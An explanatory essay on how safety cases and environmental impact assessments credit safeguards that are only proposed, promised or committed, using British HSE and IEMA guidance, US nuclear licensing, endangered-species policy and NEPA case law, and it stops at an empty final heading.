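# Committed and Proposed Safeguards in Safety Cases, and the Risk That Remains if They Fail

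## What do safety cases and impact assessments say about safeguards?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. An impact assessment is a study of the harm a project or system is likely to cause and how to reduce it, completed before anyone decides whether to go ahead. Environmental consultants write these for roads, power stations and large housing estates. The conclusions of both usually depend on safeguards, which are measures meant to lower a risk. Environmental lawyers call these measures mitigation, and engineers often call them controls.

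Some of the safeguards in safety cases and impact assessments already exist when the writer signs the document. Others have been promised, and some are only ideas. Readers have to tell these apart to judge the danger, and the usual format of these documents does little to help them.

Britain's nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Earlier practice in industries such as energy and petrochemicals was to follow fixed rules about product design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that following such rules did not make anyone examine the safety of the whole system. Some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, have since written safety cases into their safety policies.

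### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as keeping the yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people below a stated figure. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds: which version of the system, in whose hands, for how long and with which safeguards. A reviewer should presume that the system is unsafe until she finds the argument convincing.

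A safety case can include an unbuilt safeguard in its evidence or in its scope. Buhl and colleagues count documents that set out plans and policies as evidence, alongside test results and expert judgement. This is reasonable, since an emergency plan is part of what makes a site safe, but a plan to install a safeguard shows only that someone intends to install it. An unbuilt safeguard is easier to overlook in the scope. Assumptions belong there, including assumptions about how well safeguards work, and an argument can be valid within a scope that no existing system yet fits.

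The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its online safety manual, ASEMS, that early in a project assumptions are likely to stand in for missing evidence, such as trial results (*Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). The strength of the safety claim then depends on how realistic those assumptions are, so the ministry wants subject experts to review them before they reach the safety case report. The report summarises the safety case at a particular milestone and should give justified confidence that the case "is, or will be, adequate". That wording covers both a case that is adequate now and one that is only expected to become adequate. If the project has not yet brought a risk as low as is reasonably practicable, the ministry requires an uncompleted action in the hazard log, the project's running record of dangers, and the report has to carry that action forward to the next phase.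 The unfinished work is therefore on record, but someone who reads only the report's conclusion may miss it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what their authors already believed.

### The sequence of an impact assessment

In an impact assessment, the assessor first describes the baseline, which is the state of the place and its people without the project. She then predicts the project's effect on them and sets out mitigation. Any harm she expects to remain after mitigation is the residual effect, which an authority considers when deciding on the project.

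*Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* (1999), from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), a professional body, gives much the same order. Mitigation comes before the assessor judges how serious the residual effects are, so a severe effect with a good remedy is presented to the decision-maker as a mild one. Yet IAIA defines environmental impact assessment as taking place before "major decisions being taken and commitments made", so the developer may not be obliged to supply the remedy when the assessment is written. In later steps meant to deal with this, the authority sets terms when it approves the project, and someone checks that the developer meets them.

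### A store with sprinklers "to be considered"

Suppose a warehouse across the road from houses already holds drums of solvent and pesticide. In Britain, the operator of a large enough site of this kind must write a safety report, which BIS, then the business ministry, described as a written demonstration of safe operation. The report for this warehouse might contain four statements, in this order: (1) a fire among the drums could spread through the building and send toxic smoke over the houses; (2) an automatic sprinkler system is to be considered; (3) sprinklers confine fires of this kind to a small area; and (4) the risk to the neighbours is acceptable.

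The first three statements may all be true, but the fourth does not follow from them, because the third is about sprinklers and the building has none. It follows only that the risk would be acceptable if someone installed sprinklers and they worked. The fourth statement leaves out that condition, which can happen without anyone lying. The phrase "to be considered" makes the omission easy because it doesn't specify who will consider sprinklers, and the owner could satisfy it by holding one meeting and deciding against them.

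As a safety case, the report has a sensible objective (no toxic smoke at the houses), perhaps excellent evidence (trials of sprinklers in similar stores), and a coherent argument linking the two. The fault is in the scope, which describes a warehouse with sprinklers. In an impact assessment, the same fault would lie in the step from mitigation to residual effect, where the assessor would lower the estimated effects of a fire to account for sprinklers that will not be there.

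The neighbours are at risk because the drums arrived before the sprinklers were working. If the owner had written the report before putting up the building, there would have been no sprinklers but no hazard either, and an authority could have kept the drums out until the sprinklers worked. Anyone who assesses an unbuilt project has to reason about safeguards that don't exist yet. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, distinguishes reports that operators write before construction from those they write before operation. Its *Safety Report Assessment Guide* (2020), which covers chemical warehouses and was written for the 1999 version of the major-hazard regulations, observes that most opportunities to reduce risk come at the design stage.

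### Two ways to disappoint

A safeguard can fail because no one carries it out. The warehouse owner might spend the money elsewhere, or sell the business to someone who doesn't know about the planned sprinklers. A safeguard can also fail after it is installed, because the water pressure is too low, a valve is shut, or staff have stacked the drums so high that the spray doesn't reach the lower ones.

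Evidence against one of these failures is almost no evidence against the other. Trials showing that sprinklers put out solvent fires have no bearing on whether this owner will buy any, and a signed contract with an installer does not show that the pump will start. A writer can therefore present plenty of good engineering evidence without giving any evidence that the safeguard will be installed.

The people who check safeguards look at whether they are in place and whether they work. Under IAIA's principles, follow-up includes making sure that the developer has met the terms of approval and, separately, monitoring whether the mitigation is effective. HSE expects inspection to verify that the necessary controls are in place and sufficiently reliable. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* (COMAH stands for control of major accident hazards) says that each of HSE's published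 case studies of past accidents summarises the technical measures that were "missing or not implemented properly".

The second problem involves people as well as equipment. HSE warns that an operator who should shut a plant down when an alarm sounds may hesitate, or not act at all, if a shutdown is expensive. It also wants operators of hazardous sites to consider that staff may switch off an alarm or bypass a safety system. Either action could disable a safeguard that passed its test last year.

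### Status and credit

A safeguard can have one of four statuses, depending on who has undertaken to carry it out and whether anyone has done so.

| Status | Meaning | The warehouse sprinklers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone describes the measure as possible or recommends it, and no one has undertaken to carry it out | Sprinklers are "to be considered" |
| Promised | The owner says it will carry out the measure but may drop it by its own decision | The owner announces sprinklers for next year |
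| Committed | A named party is bound to carry out the measure, has the means to do so, and cannot drop it without someone else's consent | The site's permit requires sprinklers by a fixed date, the owner has set the money aside, and only the regulator can waive the requirement |
| In place | Someone has carried out the measure and checked that it works as the assessment assumes | An engineer has tested the installed system with the drums stacked as they normally are |

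Committing to a proposed safeguard makes it more likely to be built but does not change the chance that it fails once built. Only a safeguard already in place has evidence both that it exists and that it works, and that evidence becomes outdated over time.

The wording of a safeguard is a poor guide to whether it is committed or only proposed. "The owner will install sprinklers" may describe a legal duty or a hope, depending on who is bound, what binds them, and how the work will be funded. Professional labels do not settle the matter either. *Implementing the Mitigation Hierarchy from Concept to Construction* (2024), guidelines from IEMA, a British body for environmental professionals, calls mitigation "embedded" when it is an inherent part of the project's design, and "additional" when the assessment has identified a need for it to deal with significant effects. These labels classify measures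 by where they come from, so sprinklers on the architect's drawings count as embedded even if no one has installed them.

Credit is the reduction in estimated risk that an assessor grants to a safeguard. She gives sprinklers full credit if she estimates the risk from a fire as though working sprinklers would contain it, and no credit if she estimates it as though the building had none. She can also give partial credit, which takes some calculation. Her decision doesn't change how dangerous the warehouse is, only how dangerous the reader believes it to be, which may affect whether an authority lets the drums stay.

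### What "residual" leaves open

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, but professions differ on which safeguards to count. When HSE decides how thorough an assessment should be, it considers the risk that remains after the measures "the Operator has put in place". IAIA defines residual impacts as those "that cannot be mitigated", which assumes that the developer will mitigate everything it can. Feakins and colleagues similarly describe residual risks as those that developers cannot fully design out. A "risk owner", the person accountable for the risk, must then accept these risks or spend more on reducing them.

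These readings give very different results for the warehouse. The residual risk today is a fire that spreads through the whole building, but after every plan succeeds it is a small fire under working sprinklers. A manager who signs a form accepting "the residual risk" could be accepting either, and the neighbours face the larger one until the sprinklers are installed. For such intervals, the Ministry of Defence's ASEMS allows a project to go ahead with "caveats" on its safety case, such as limits on how people may use the equipment, provided that the responsible official has considered how to enforce them and whether they create new dangers. On the same principle, the warehouse owner could keep pesticide out of the building until the sprinklers worked.

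HSE has itself counted proposed measures when deciding whether a risk was acceptable. It studied the danger to the public on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, from a group of major hazard sites and a planned refinery. In its 1978 report, HSE found the risks unacceptable, and the companies agreed that they had to reduce them. In its second report, in 1981, it took account of the proposed measures and of better assessment methods, and estimated the risks to be about 20 times lower. HSE decided that no further reduction was necessary. Critics objected that it was accepting too much risk, and it replied that such decisions depend on the facts of each case. That 20-fold reduction combines the effect of the proposed measures with the effect of better calculation, which does not make anyone safer. A resident could not tell from the combined figure how much of the improvement depended on the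 companies doing what they had proposed.

### Three answers

Practice gives three answers to the question of what an assessor should do with a safeguard that may never arrive.

The most permissive approach is disclosure, which lets the assessor describe the safeguard and estimate its benefit if she also states how likely it is to be carried out and to work. Environmental review in the United States broadly takes this approach. It suits early studies, when the developer has settled little, and it leaves the decision with the people accountable for it. However, they can still approve a warehouse after reading that its sprinklers are unlikely to be installed.

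A stricter rule credits a safeguard only if it is binding. Ireland's environmental regulator, the EPA, moved toward this rule when it advised Clare County Council that its development plan should include "clear commitments to implement" the mitigation measures. In Britain, a developer's commitments for the building phase go into a construction environmental management plan, which IEMA says all contractors should comply with. The rule works only if these commitments are enforced. According to IEMA's guidelines, its members find that "too often" developers carry out construction-phase mitigation inadequately and authorities do too little to monitor and enforce the conditions they have set. These reports are not a count, but they come from the practitioners who run the system.

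Under the strictest approach, an assessor credits only safeguards already in place. HSE's guide mostly follows this approach, requiring operators to show that they have identified and implemented all necessary measures. HSE also expects operators to list practical improvements they have not made and justify leaving them out. Sprinklers "to be considered" would belong on that list. The approach is hard to dispute for a warehouse already full of drums, since the smoke would reach the houses whatever the owner intends. A project that has not been built has no safeguards to credit, so the approach works only if the authority gives permission to build and then, after an inspection, separate permission to operate.

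## What makes a safeguard committed rather than proposed?

An assessor who credits only binding safeguards can use eight tests to help check that a party is bound to act, has the means to do so and cannot withdraw unilaterally. No single authority lists all eight, but most appear in American endangered species rules, American nuclear licensing or British guidance on environmental assessment.

### Eight tests

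Applied to the warehouse sprinklers, the tests separate wording like this:

| Test | Wording that passes | Wording that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specific action | "will install sprinklers above every rack" | "will consider sprinklers" |
| Responsible party | "The owner, as permit holder, will install sprinklers" | "Sprinklers will be installed" |
| Legal authority | "The owner holds the freehold and has consent to connect to the water main" | "subject to the landlord's agreement" |
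| Money | "The owner has set aside the full contract price" | "as budgets allow" |
| Date | "by 30 June" | "in due course" |
| Measurable standard | "at least 200 litres a minute from every sprinkler" | "to a suitable standard" |
| Enforcement | "The permit requires sprinklers, and the regulator may close the store without them" | "The owner takes its neighbours' safety seriously" |
| Control over changes | "Only the regulator may alter or waive this requirement" | "The owner will keep this plan under review" |

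The phrases that pass are still only claims, and an owner can write "has set aside" about money it doesn't have. But the assessor can check them against a permit, a title deed or a bank statement, which she can't do with "in due course".

The difference between "will install by 30 June" and "will consider" is obvious, but other verbs can be misleading. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and audits what their operators have undertaken to do. In its staff instruction LIC-105, the NRC (2013) told auditors to check whether an operator had undertaken to perform an action or only to initiate one. For example, revising a procedure is performing an action, but submitting a request to revise it is only initiating one. Similarly, a warehouse owner who undertakes to "seek quotations for sprinklers" could do so and never install any.

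A promise to write a plan has a similar weakness. In *Delivering Quality Development*, a British guide that IEMA has since replaced, Ricketts, Welburn and colleagues (2016) suggested that early documents avoid rigid environmental limits and say that the contractor "will provide a traffic management plan" before work starts. This wording leaves room for details that nobody knows yet, and it names a party, an action and a deadline. But it sets no standard for the traffic, so a poor plan would satisfy it. In IEMA's newer version of the example, the local planning authority must approve the plan. That is an improvement, but an assessor writing before the approval still doesn't know how strict the plan will be.

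Naming the responsible party matters more as a project gets older. IEMA warns that years can pass between consent and construction, and that the developer may sell the project before work starts, so that the people who knew about its safeguards are no longer there. It suggests using a register of commitments, as English highways projects do. Each entry gives the action and its objective, the person responsible, the date or project stage, and the criteria for deciding whether that person has achieved it.

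Vague safeguards are also hard to enforce. A British planning authority can make a safeguard a condition of planning permission, but national policy allows this only if the condition is necessary, relevant, enforceable, precise and reasonable. A condition that required only "a suitable standard" would probably not be precise enough. If a developer breaches a valid condition, the authority may be able to serve a notice, seek an injunction or prosecute.

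### Three levels of nuclear undertaking

A committed safeguard often differs from a promised one in who controls later changes to it, and American nuclear regulation is largely organised around that question. A reactor's "licensing basis" is the set of requirements, documents and undertakings that govern how its operator runs it. RIS 2000-17, a notice to every operator, described a three-level hierarchy (NRC, 2000).

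| Level | Examples | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Regulations, orders and licence conditions | The operator generally needs NRC's approval first |
| Mandated licensing documents | The updated final safety analysis report | The operator follows NRC's rules on content, changes and reporting |
| Regulatory commitments | An action the operator has undertaken in a letter to NRC | The operator manages the change through its own procedures |

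A regulatory commitment is only a promised safeguard, despite its name. NRC expects operators to honour these commitments in good faith but acknowledges that they are not legally binding. Operators manage them using NEI 99-04, guidance that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, sent to NRC (Pietrangelo, 1999) and that NRC accepted. It describes how an operator can change or delete a commitment and when it should tell NRC, which is not the same as asking for NRC's consent. The process was partly meant to give operators the confidence to drop commitments that had proved inefficient or ineffective.

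If an operator fails to do what it committed to do, the NRC can issue a Notice of Deviation, which is an administrative measure. It can also issue an order if it finds a regulatory deficiency. But the commitment itself gives the NRC less power over the operator than a licence condition would.

NRC has deliberately kept this weak category. Its staff concluded that commitments make licensing more flexible and efficient and maintain the flow of information, and that these advantages usually outweigh the lack of legal force. The argument is reasonable as long as nothing important depends on a commitment. To prevent such dependence, NRC prohibits its staff from relying on a regulatory commitment for any part of an approval when they write the safety evaluation, which gives the grounds for approving an operator's request.

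Suppose an operator applies to change its licence and offers to test a certain pump every month. If the reviewer would approve the change without the tests, the tests can remain a regulatory commitment. If approval depends on them, the reviewer must "escalate" the commitment, either by making it an obligation, such as a licence condition, or by having it written into a mandated licensing document. Once the tests are a licence condition, the operator needs a licence amendment to stop them. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2011 that staff may have accepted commitments where they needed obligations.

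Safeguards in mandated licensing documents are harder to classify as committed or proposed. An operator can often change such a document without asking the regulator first, but it must follow the regulator's rules when it does. A safeguard in the document is committed only if those rules would stop the operator from dropping it without the regulator's approval.

A safeguard's label can also stay the same after its status changes. Most of the commitments that operators made when renewing their licences went into safety analysis reports, but a few became licence conditions. NRC found that its own documents still used the word "commitments" for these conditions, and it warned staff to check which procedure governed each change. An assessor should likewise ask who can alter a safeguard, whatever its owner calls it, including when it is an AI developer's pledge in a policy that the developer can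 rewrite.

### Will anyone do it, and will it work?

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires two U.S. agencies, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, to decide whether to list a species as threatened or endangered. States and landowners sometimes offer conservation plans that might make listing unnecessary, but the agencies may have to decide before anyone has carried out the plans. Courts ruled against the agencies in cases involving such plans for coho salmon and the Barton Springs salamander. Partly in response, the agencies adopted the Policy for Evaluation of Conservation Efforts, published in the Federal Register (2003).

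Under this policy the agencies judge the certainty of implementation separately from the certainty of effectiveness. They use nine criteria for implementation:

1. The plan identifies the conservation effort, the parties who will carry it out, and the staff, funding and other resources they need.
2. It describes the parties' legal authority and their commitment to proceed.
3. It describes the legal procedures they must complete, such as environmental review, and indicates that these do not prevent them from committing to the effort.
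4. It identifies the permits and permissions they need and shows with a high level of certainty that they will obtain them.
5. It states how much voluntary participation the effort needs and shows, again with a high level of certainty, that the parties will get it.
6. The necessary laws and regulations are in place.
7. There is a high level of certainty that the parties will obtain the funding.
8. The plan has a schedule with interim completion dates.
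9. All parties to the plan have approved it.

Six more criteria concern effectiveness:

1. The plan describes the threats to the species and how the effort reduces them.
2. It states explicit interim objectives and dates for achieving them.
3. It sets out the necessary steps in detail.
4. It identifies measurable, scientifically valid signs of success and the standards for judging progress.
5. It provides for monitoring and reporting on both implementation and effectiveness.
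6. It incorporates adaptive management, which means adjusting the work in light of what the parties learn.

The agencies don't treat these lists as complete, because whether a conservation effort works also depends on local conditions. An artificial wetland, for instance, may fail because of the soil or the water chemistry.

Two of the agencies' examples show why they judge implementation and effectiveness separately. In one, a state has just approved a programme to stop people collecting a rare reptile. The programme has no record of implementation or effectiveness, so the agencies would look at evidence such as whether the state can enforce its rules and monitor compliance. In the other, a state already pays landowners to fence livestock away from streams. The state no longer has to prove that it will carry out the programme, but the agencies would still want to know how many landowners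 had joined, for how long, and whether the fences reduced the threat to the species.

The agencies judge each effort in a plan individually. An effort that is not sufficiently certain to be implemented and effective cannot count towards a decision not to list the species, however strong the rest of the plan is. If a plan for the warehouse included a funded sprinkler system and a hope of moving the pesticide elsewhere, only the sprinklers could count under this approach, and only if they were likely enough to work.

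During consultation, some commenters suggested that a plan should only have to explain how its parties would obtain money, attract volunteers or overcome legal barriers. The agencies refused, since a party's explanation of how it intends to find money does not show that it will. They also declined to require a good track record, which would have excluded newcomers, but accepted that past performance could support a party's credibility. They answered the complaint that demanding resources "up-front" would discourage voluntary agreements by saying that people would be more willing to take part if their efforts were more likely to affect the decision.

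The policy has two limits as a test of commitment. First, it gives no figure for "a high level of certainty", and commenters objected that the criteria were vague. The agencies answered that species and threats vary too much for anything but case-by-case judgement. That is probably true, but it means two assessors can disagree about the same plan. Second, the policy has no criterion for who controls later changes. Instead, the agencies said in the Federal Register that they would track any effort they had relied on and reconsider the species' status if the parties missed the schedule or the objectives. A voluntary agreement can therefore earn credit under the policy and still be a promised safeguard, because a party may be free to leave.

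### Designed in, still to do, or required anyway

British environmental assessors use a different classification, based on how a safeguard enters a project. IEMA distinguishes three classes:

- **Primary mitigation** is part of the project's location or design, such as a lower building that spoils less of a view, or a buried cable in place of an overhead line.
- **Secondary mitigation** needs further action after consent, such as limits on lighting that depend on a detailed layout the developer has yet to submit.
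- **Tertiary mitigation** would happen with or without the assessment, because the law requires it or because it is standard practice. Emission controls that an industrial chimney must have by law are an example.

IEMA prefers these terms to "embedded" and "additional", which different consultants use for different combinations of the three. It considers secondary mitigation the most likely to be left undone or applied ineffectively, so assessors should report a project's effects both with and without it. They may assume that the developer will definitely deliver primary and tertiary mitigation, and need not report the effects without them.

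This keeps reports short, but "definitely" is too strong. For tertiary mitigation, IEMA asks only that the person coordinating the assessment be confident that the measure is more than 90% likely to happen without further work in the assessment. Assessors can therefore treat a measure that is 91% likely as certain, and the reader doesn't learn what would happen without it. The class also includes both legal duties and customs. Building contractors may behave considerately as standard practice, but if no rule or contract requires this, a contractor under pressure can stop.

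Primary mitigation can disappear as well. In IEMA's example, a building's glass front would dazzle drivers at a nearby junction, so the designers add solid horizontal fins, which count as primary mitigation as soon as they are part of the design. But assessors usually work from a "design freeze", a temporary pause in design work, and some details are settled only after the developer appoints a contractor. The contractor often has strong incentives to cut costs and no similar incentive to protect the environment. IEMA notes that the cheaper option a contractor proposes is often one the project team had already rejected on environmental grounds. Ricketts and colleagues described mitigation being "eroded through value engineering", the industry's term for this kind of cost-cutting.

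Whether the fins are protected depends on the planning permission. If it ties the developer to drawings that show them, removing them may require an amendment, which the authority can refuse. If it fixes only the building's height and footprint, the developer can leave the fins out of the detailed design, and this is more likely when nobody has recorded what they were for. The same applies to sprinklers on an architect's drawing.

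A safeguard's good record on other sites does not show that anyone is bound to use it on a new project, or on what scale. Some consultants still think that regulators are too cautious about designs that are not yet final. In *When is a mitigation measure no longer a mitigation?*, Clemmey and Rothwell imagine a coastal project that may disturb acid sulphate soils. Engineers have managed such soils successfully for decades, but the assessor cannot rely on the standard methods because the project has no finished design or contractor and nobody knows how much earth it will move. They would rather spend the effort on less familiar problems, and they have a point about effort, but the project still lacks a commitment to use the standard methods.

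### Money, duties and third parties

A safeguard can pass most of the tests and still fail an important one. Suppose the warehouse owner has approved the budget for sprinklers and put the money in a separate account, but no permit or agreement mentions them. The sprinklers will probably be installed, but they are only promised, because the owner can move the money back. Under NRC's rule, a reviewer could not base an approval on them. The American conservation agencies might give credit for a comparable measure, because their policy depends on how certain the measure is, not on whether anyone is legally required to carry it out.

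Cancelling a committed safeguard has to require the consent of someone with a reason to refuse on grounds of safety, such as a regulator, or the neighbours if they are parties to a binding agreement. A signed contract with an installer is not enough, even though the owner needs the installer's consent to cancel. The installer wants to be paid, and will probably agree to leave the warehouse as it is if the cancellation fee is large enough.

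Now suppose the permit requires sprinklers by 30 June and the owner is nearly bankrupt. This safeguard is not committed either, because the owner lacks the means to install it. An assessor should give it no more credit than a promised safeguard until the money exists, although it does not quite fit that definition because the owner has no right to drop it. The conservation agencies reached a similar conclusion about funding in the Federal Register, where they said that a financial plan and a description of each party's obligations were useful but did not provide enough certainty.

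A permit can reduce the danger of an unfunded safeguard by prohibiting the hazardous activity until the safeguard is in place. If a permit requires sprinklers by 30 June and the drums are already inside, an owner who runs out of money leaves the neighbours exposed while the regulator decides what to do. If the permit instead prohibits storing drums until the sprinklers have passed their test, the building stays empty when the money runs out. British authorities can impose conditions that a developer must meet before starting work, though national policy discourages such conditions without clear justification. A serious hazard whose control depends on an unfunded safeguard would seem to justify them.

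A safeguard may also depend on someone other than the owner. The sprinklers may need a larger water main, which only the water company can lay. The owner's permit does not bind the company, so "the water company will upgrade the main" is at best a prediction, even in a document that the owner has signed. The assessor has to apply the tests to the company by asking whether it has agreed to a date, has the money, and would need anyone's permission to withdraw. When a conservation plan depends on landowners opening their land, the agencies likewise want to be highly certain that enough of them will take part. When an industry group negotiates for reactor operators, NRC requires the group to state that it has authority to make the commitment for them, or each operator to make it separately.

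Contractors are different because the owner chooses them and can usually keep the legal duty. IEMA points out that a developer that hires a contractor to carry out mitigation remains responsible for the conditions of its planning permission, and faces any penalty for a breach even if it then sues the contractor. The exception is when the contractor holds a separate licence in its name, for example to discharge run-off. Enforcement then falls on the contractor, and the developer has less control over whether the work gets done.

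## What must a US environmental review say about mitigation that may not happen?

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the main US law on environmental assessment, a federal agency can approve a project even if the project's safeguards fail all eight tests of commitment. Since 1970, NEPA has required agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as issuing a permit for a mine, before they decide. It does not require them to choose the least harmful option, although other statutes, such as those that protect species, may limit the choice. An agency's duty under NEPA is therefore to disclose what may go wrong, including that a safeguard may never be put in place.

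NEPA also created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), an office that advises the President. In 1978 CEQ issued regulations that other agencies had to follow, and it later added guidance on how to apply them. It removed the regulations in 2025 and has since withdrawn its most specific advice on mitigation that may not happen.

The depth of a study depends on how much harm the agency expects. NEPA requires an environmental impact statement, the full study, for a major action with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for actions that probably have no such effect, or whose effects are unknown. If the agency concludes that there will be no significant effect, it can make a finding of no significant impact and skip the full statement, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template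 NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025). A categorical exclusion removes the need for either study for classes of action that the agency has decided normally do no significant harm. It is the most common form of review, according to *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### A ski resort and a deer herd

In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service, which manages the land, prepared an environmental impact statement with state and county officials. The dispute over that statement reached the Supreme Court as *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989, reproduced on FindLaw).

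The Forest Service expected the ski runs to do little harm. It was more worried about development on private land in the valley below, where wood stoves and fireplaces in new houses could push air quality below state standards. The development would also disturb the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15 percent, while the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50 percent.

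State and local governments controlled most of the remedies. For example, the county could limit wood stoves and rezone land, and local government could buy the tracts the deer needed most. The Forest Service described its proposed steps as conceptual and said it would make them more specific later. Yet it predicted that the air quality measures would "greatly reduce" the effects, and wrote that rezoning to protect the deer "is essential and will occur". The Forest Service had no power to rezone private land, so it was describing a proposed safeguard as if it were a committed one.

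In 1984 the regional forester decided to issue a permit for a ski resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers. The permit did not allow construction to begin, because that required more environmental analysis and approval of a master plan. Four organisations that opposed the resort sued. The magistrate who tried the case found that the environmental impact statement contained "not much more" than a list of mitigation measures, but that this was enough to satisfy the law. An appeals court disagreed, holding that the Forest Service could not rely on measures that nobody had yet developed or assessed, and had to develop them before granting the permit.

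The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, though it agreed that an impact statement must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail. NEPA requires agencies to report the adverse effects "which cannot be avoided", and an agency can't identify these without considering how far it could avoid each effect. The Court also reasoned that a harm that a trivial public expense would fix is less serious than one that vast sums would only reduce, and readers can't tell the two apart unless the agency discusses the remedies. CEQ's regulations required this discussion more explicitly.

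But the Court saw a "fundamental distinction" between discussing mitigation and adopting a complete plan for it. Only the state and local governments could protect the valley's air and deer, and the Court thought it would make little sense to stop the Forest Service from acting until they decided what to do. It gave more weight to the fact that NEPA prescribes a process, not a result. NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action", so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd.

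The appeals court had also called for a "worst case analysis" of the effect on the deer, because good information was lacking. CEQ had once required such analyses but dropped the requirement in 1986 because it thought they overemphasised highly speculative harms. Under its replacement rule, agencies had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and still describe remote but severe consequences. The Supreme Court accepted the change.

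*Robertson* leaves a gap when mitigation is doubtful, because an agency could describe rezoning in detail, including which land it would cover and how many deer it would save, without saying whether the county was likely to adopt it.

### How likely is the mitigation?

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had addressed this problem eight years earlier in *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981). It contains CEQ's answers to the questions that officials running NEPA reviews raised most often at meetings with its staff around the country in 1980. Question 19b is about mitigation measures that are outside the agency's control or that the responsible body is unlikely to adopt or enforce.

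The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) said that an impact statement should list every relevant and reasonable mitigation measure, even if nobody had committed to it. The agency preparing the statement also had to indicate how likely each measure was to happen. It should acknowledge any history of opposition to such measures or failure to enforce them, and report if a measure would not be ready for a long time.

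The Supreme Court gave a good reason in *Robertson* for listing safeguards that nobody has undertaken to carry out: an impact statement warns other public bodies of the harm to expect and gives them time to prevent it. If the Forest Service had left out rezoning because the county had not agreed to it, the county would have been less likely to consider it.

Stating how likely the mitigation is keeps this list from making the project look safer than it is. At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service would have had to report whether the county had started work on rezoning, whether landowners opposed it, and how well the county enforced its existing zoning, rather than simply writing that rezoning "will occur". If the new rules would take years to adopt, readers needed to know that houses might be built on the winter range in the meantime.

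Question 19b did not call for a separate estimate of the effects without the mitigation measure, so an agency could call rezoning "uncertain" and still describe only what would happen to the valley if the rezoning went ahead. It also had little legal force, because CEQ said that its answers imposed no requirements beyond those in the regulations. An opponent in court would have needed to show that the agency had breached a regulation or NEPA itself.

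### When mitigation replaces the full study

Sandy Butte had a full impact statement. An agency can sometimes avoid writing one by committing to mitigation, in what is known as a mitigated finding of no significant impact:

1. The agency prepares an environmental assessment and finds that the project might have a significant effect, which would normally call for a full statement.
2. It identifies measures that would bring the effect below the level of significance.
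3. It commits to carrying out the measures, or to making the applicant do so, for instance through a condition in a permit.
4. It issues a finding of no significant impact that describes the measures and depends on them.
5. It goes ahead without a full statement.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) originally suggested in its Forty Questions that an agency still needed a full environmental impact statement even if it had developed mitigation during the shorter environmental assessment. CEQ's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies on the Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011) later approved findings of no significant impact that relied on mitigation, as long as the mitigation was enforceable.

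Suppose the Forest Service plans a road that will wash silt into a trout stream, and proposes traps to catch the silt. In a full statement, readers can see what the silt would do, compare other routes, and learn that the traps may not be installed. If they aren't, the harm to the stream is roughly what the Forest Service predicted. With a mitigated finding, the Forest Service skips the full statement because of the traps. Failing to install them then causes significant harm that the agency never fully studied, and its justification for skipping the study turns out to be false. CEQ accepted that such a failure "calls into question the basis for" the finding.

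Mitigation that replaces a full study therefore needs firmer backing than mitigation listed inside one. However, a full statement does not require anyone to protect the stream, while an agency that wants to avoid a long study has a reason to accept binding measures that protect it. The trout may be better off with a mitigated finding, but only if the agency carries out those measures. CEQ noted that practitioners had complained for years about weak monitoring. At one regional meeting, several said that the parties responsible for monitoring were "rarely identified or easily held accountable".

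### Authority, standards and monitoring

In the 2011 guidance, CEQ advised agencies not to commit to mitigation unless they had sufficient legal authority and expected to have the resources. The authority could be the agency's own or another public body's, as when a state agency controls pollution through its permits. An agency that chose an option outside its own jurisdiction was supposed to identify who had authority over the mitigation. It was also supposed to consider the consequences if nobody carried out the mitigation, whereas Question 19b covered only how likely that was.

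CEQ wanted agencies to state commitments as measurable performance standards or expected results, with a start date and a duration. For the road, a commitment would limit how much silt may reach the stream and require the traps to be working before excavation starts and for as long as the banks are bare. An agency that funded or licensed someone else's project was also supposed to make the mitigation a condition of the grant or permit.

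CEQ distinguished implementation monitoring from effectiveness monitoring, much as the conservation agencies judge implementation and effectiveness separately. For the road, an inspector would count the traps to check implementation, and a biologist would measure the silt to check effectiveness. The biologist would also need measurements from before construction to tell whether the stream had become dirtier.

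CEQ's regulations called for monitoring only in "important cases". The guidance left agencies to judge which cases were important from factors such as human health, protected resources, public interest and the intensity of the expected effects. Monitoring was essential in important cases where a finding of no significant impact depended on the mitigation.

CEQ's remedies for failed mitigation were mild. Some commenters on the draft objected to any duty to restart a review, and CEQ replied that it was imposing none. If an agency still had a decision to make about the project, CEQ said it should consider fixing the problem and supplementing its study. The agency could also analyse substitute measures in advance. Once it had no decision left, it could still enforce any conditions in its permits, but otherwise it could mainly use what it learned from the failure in future reviews.

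One commenter suggested that an agency should disclose in its original analysis if it would lack the power to correct a serious failure. CEQ responded that an agency's commitments and remedies both rest on its existing legal authority. That is correct, but people affected by a failure still would not know how long the agency would be able to help them.

### If the money may fail

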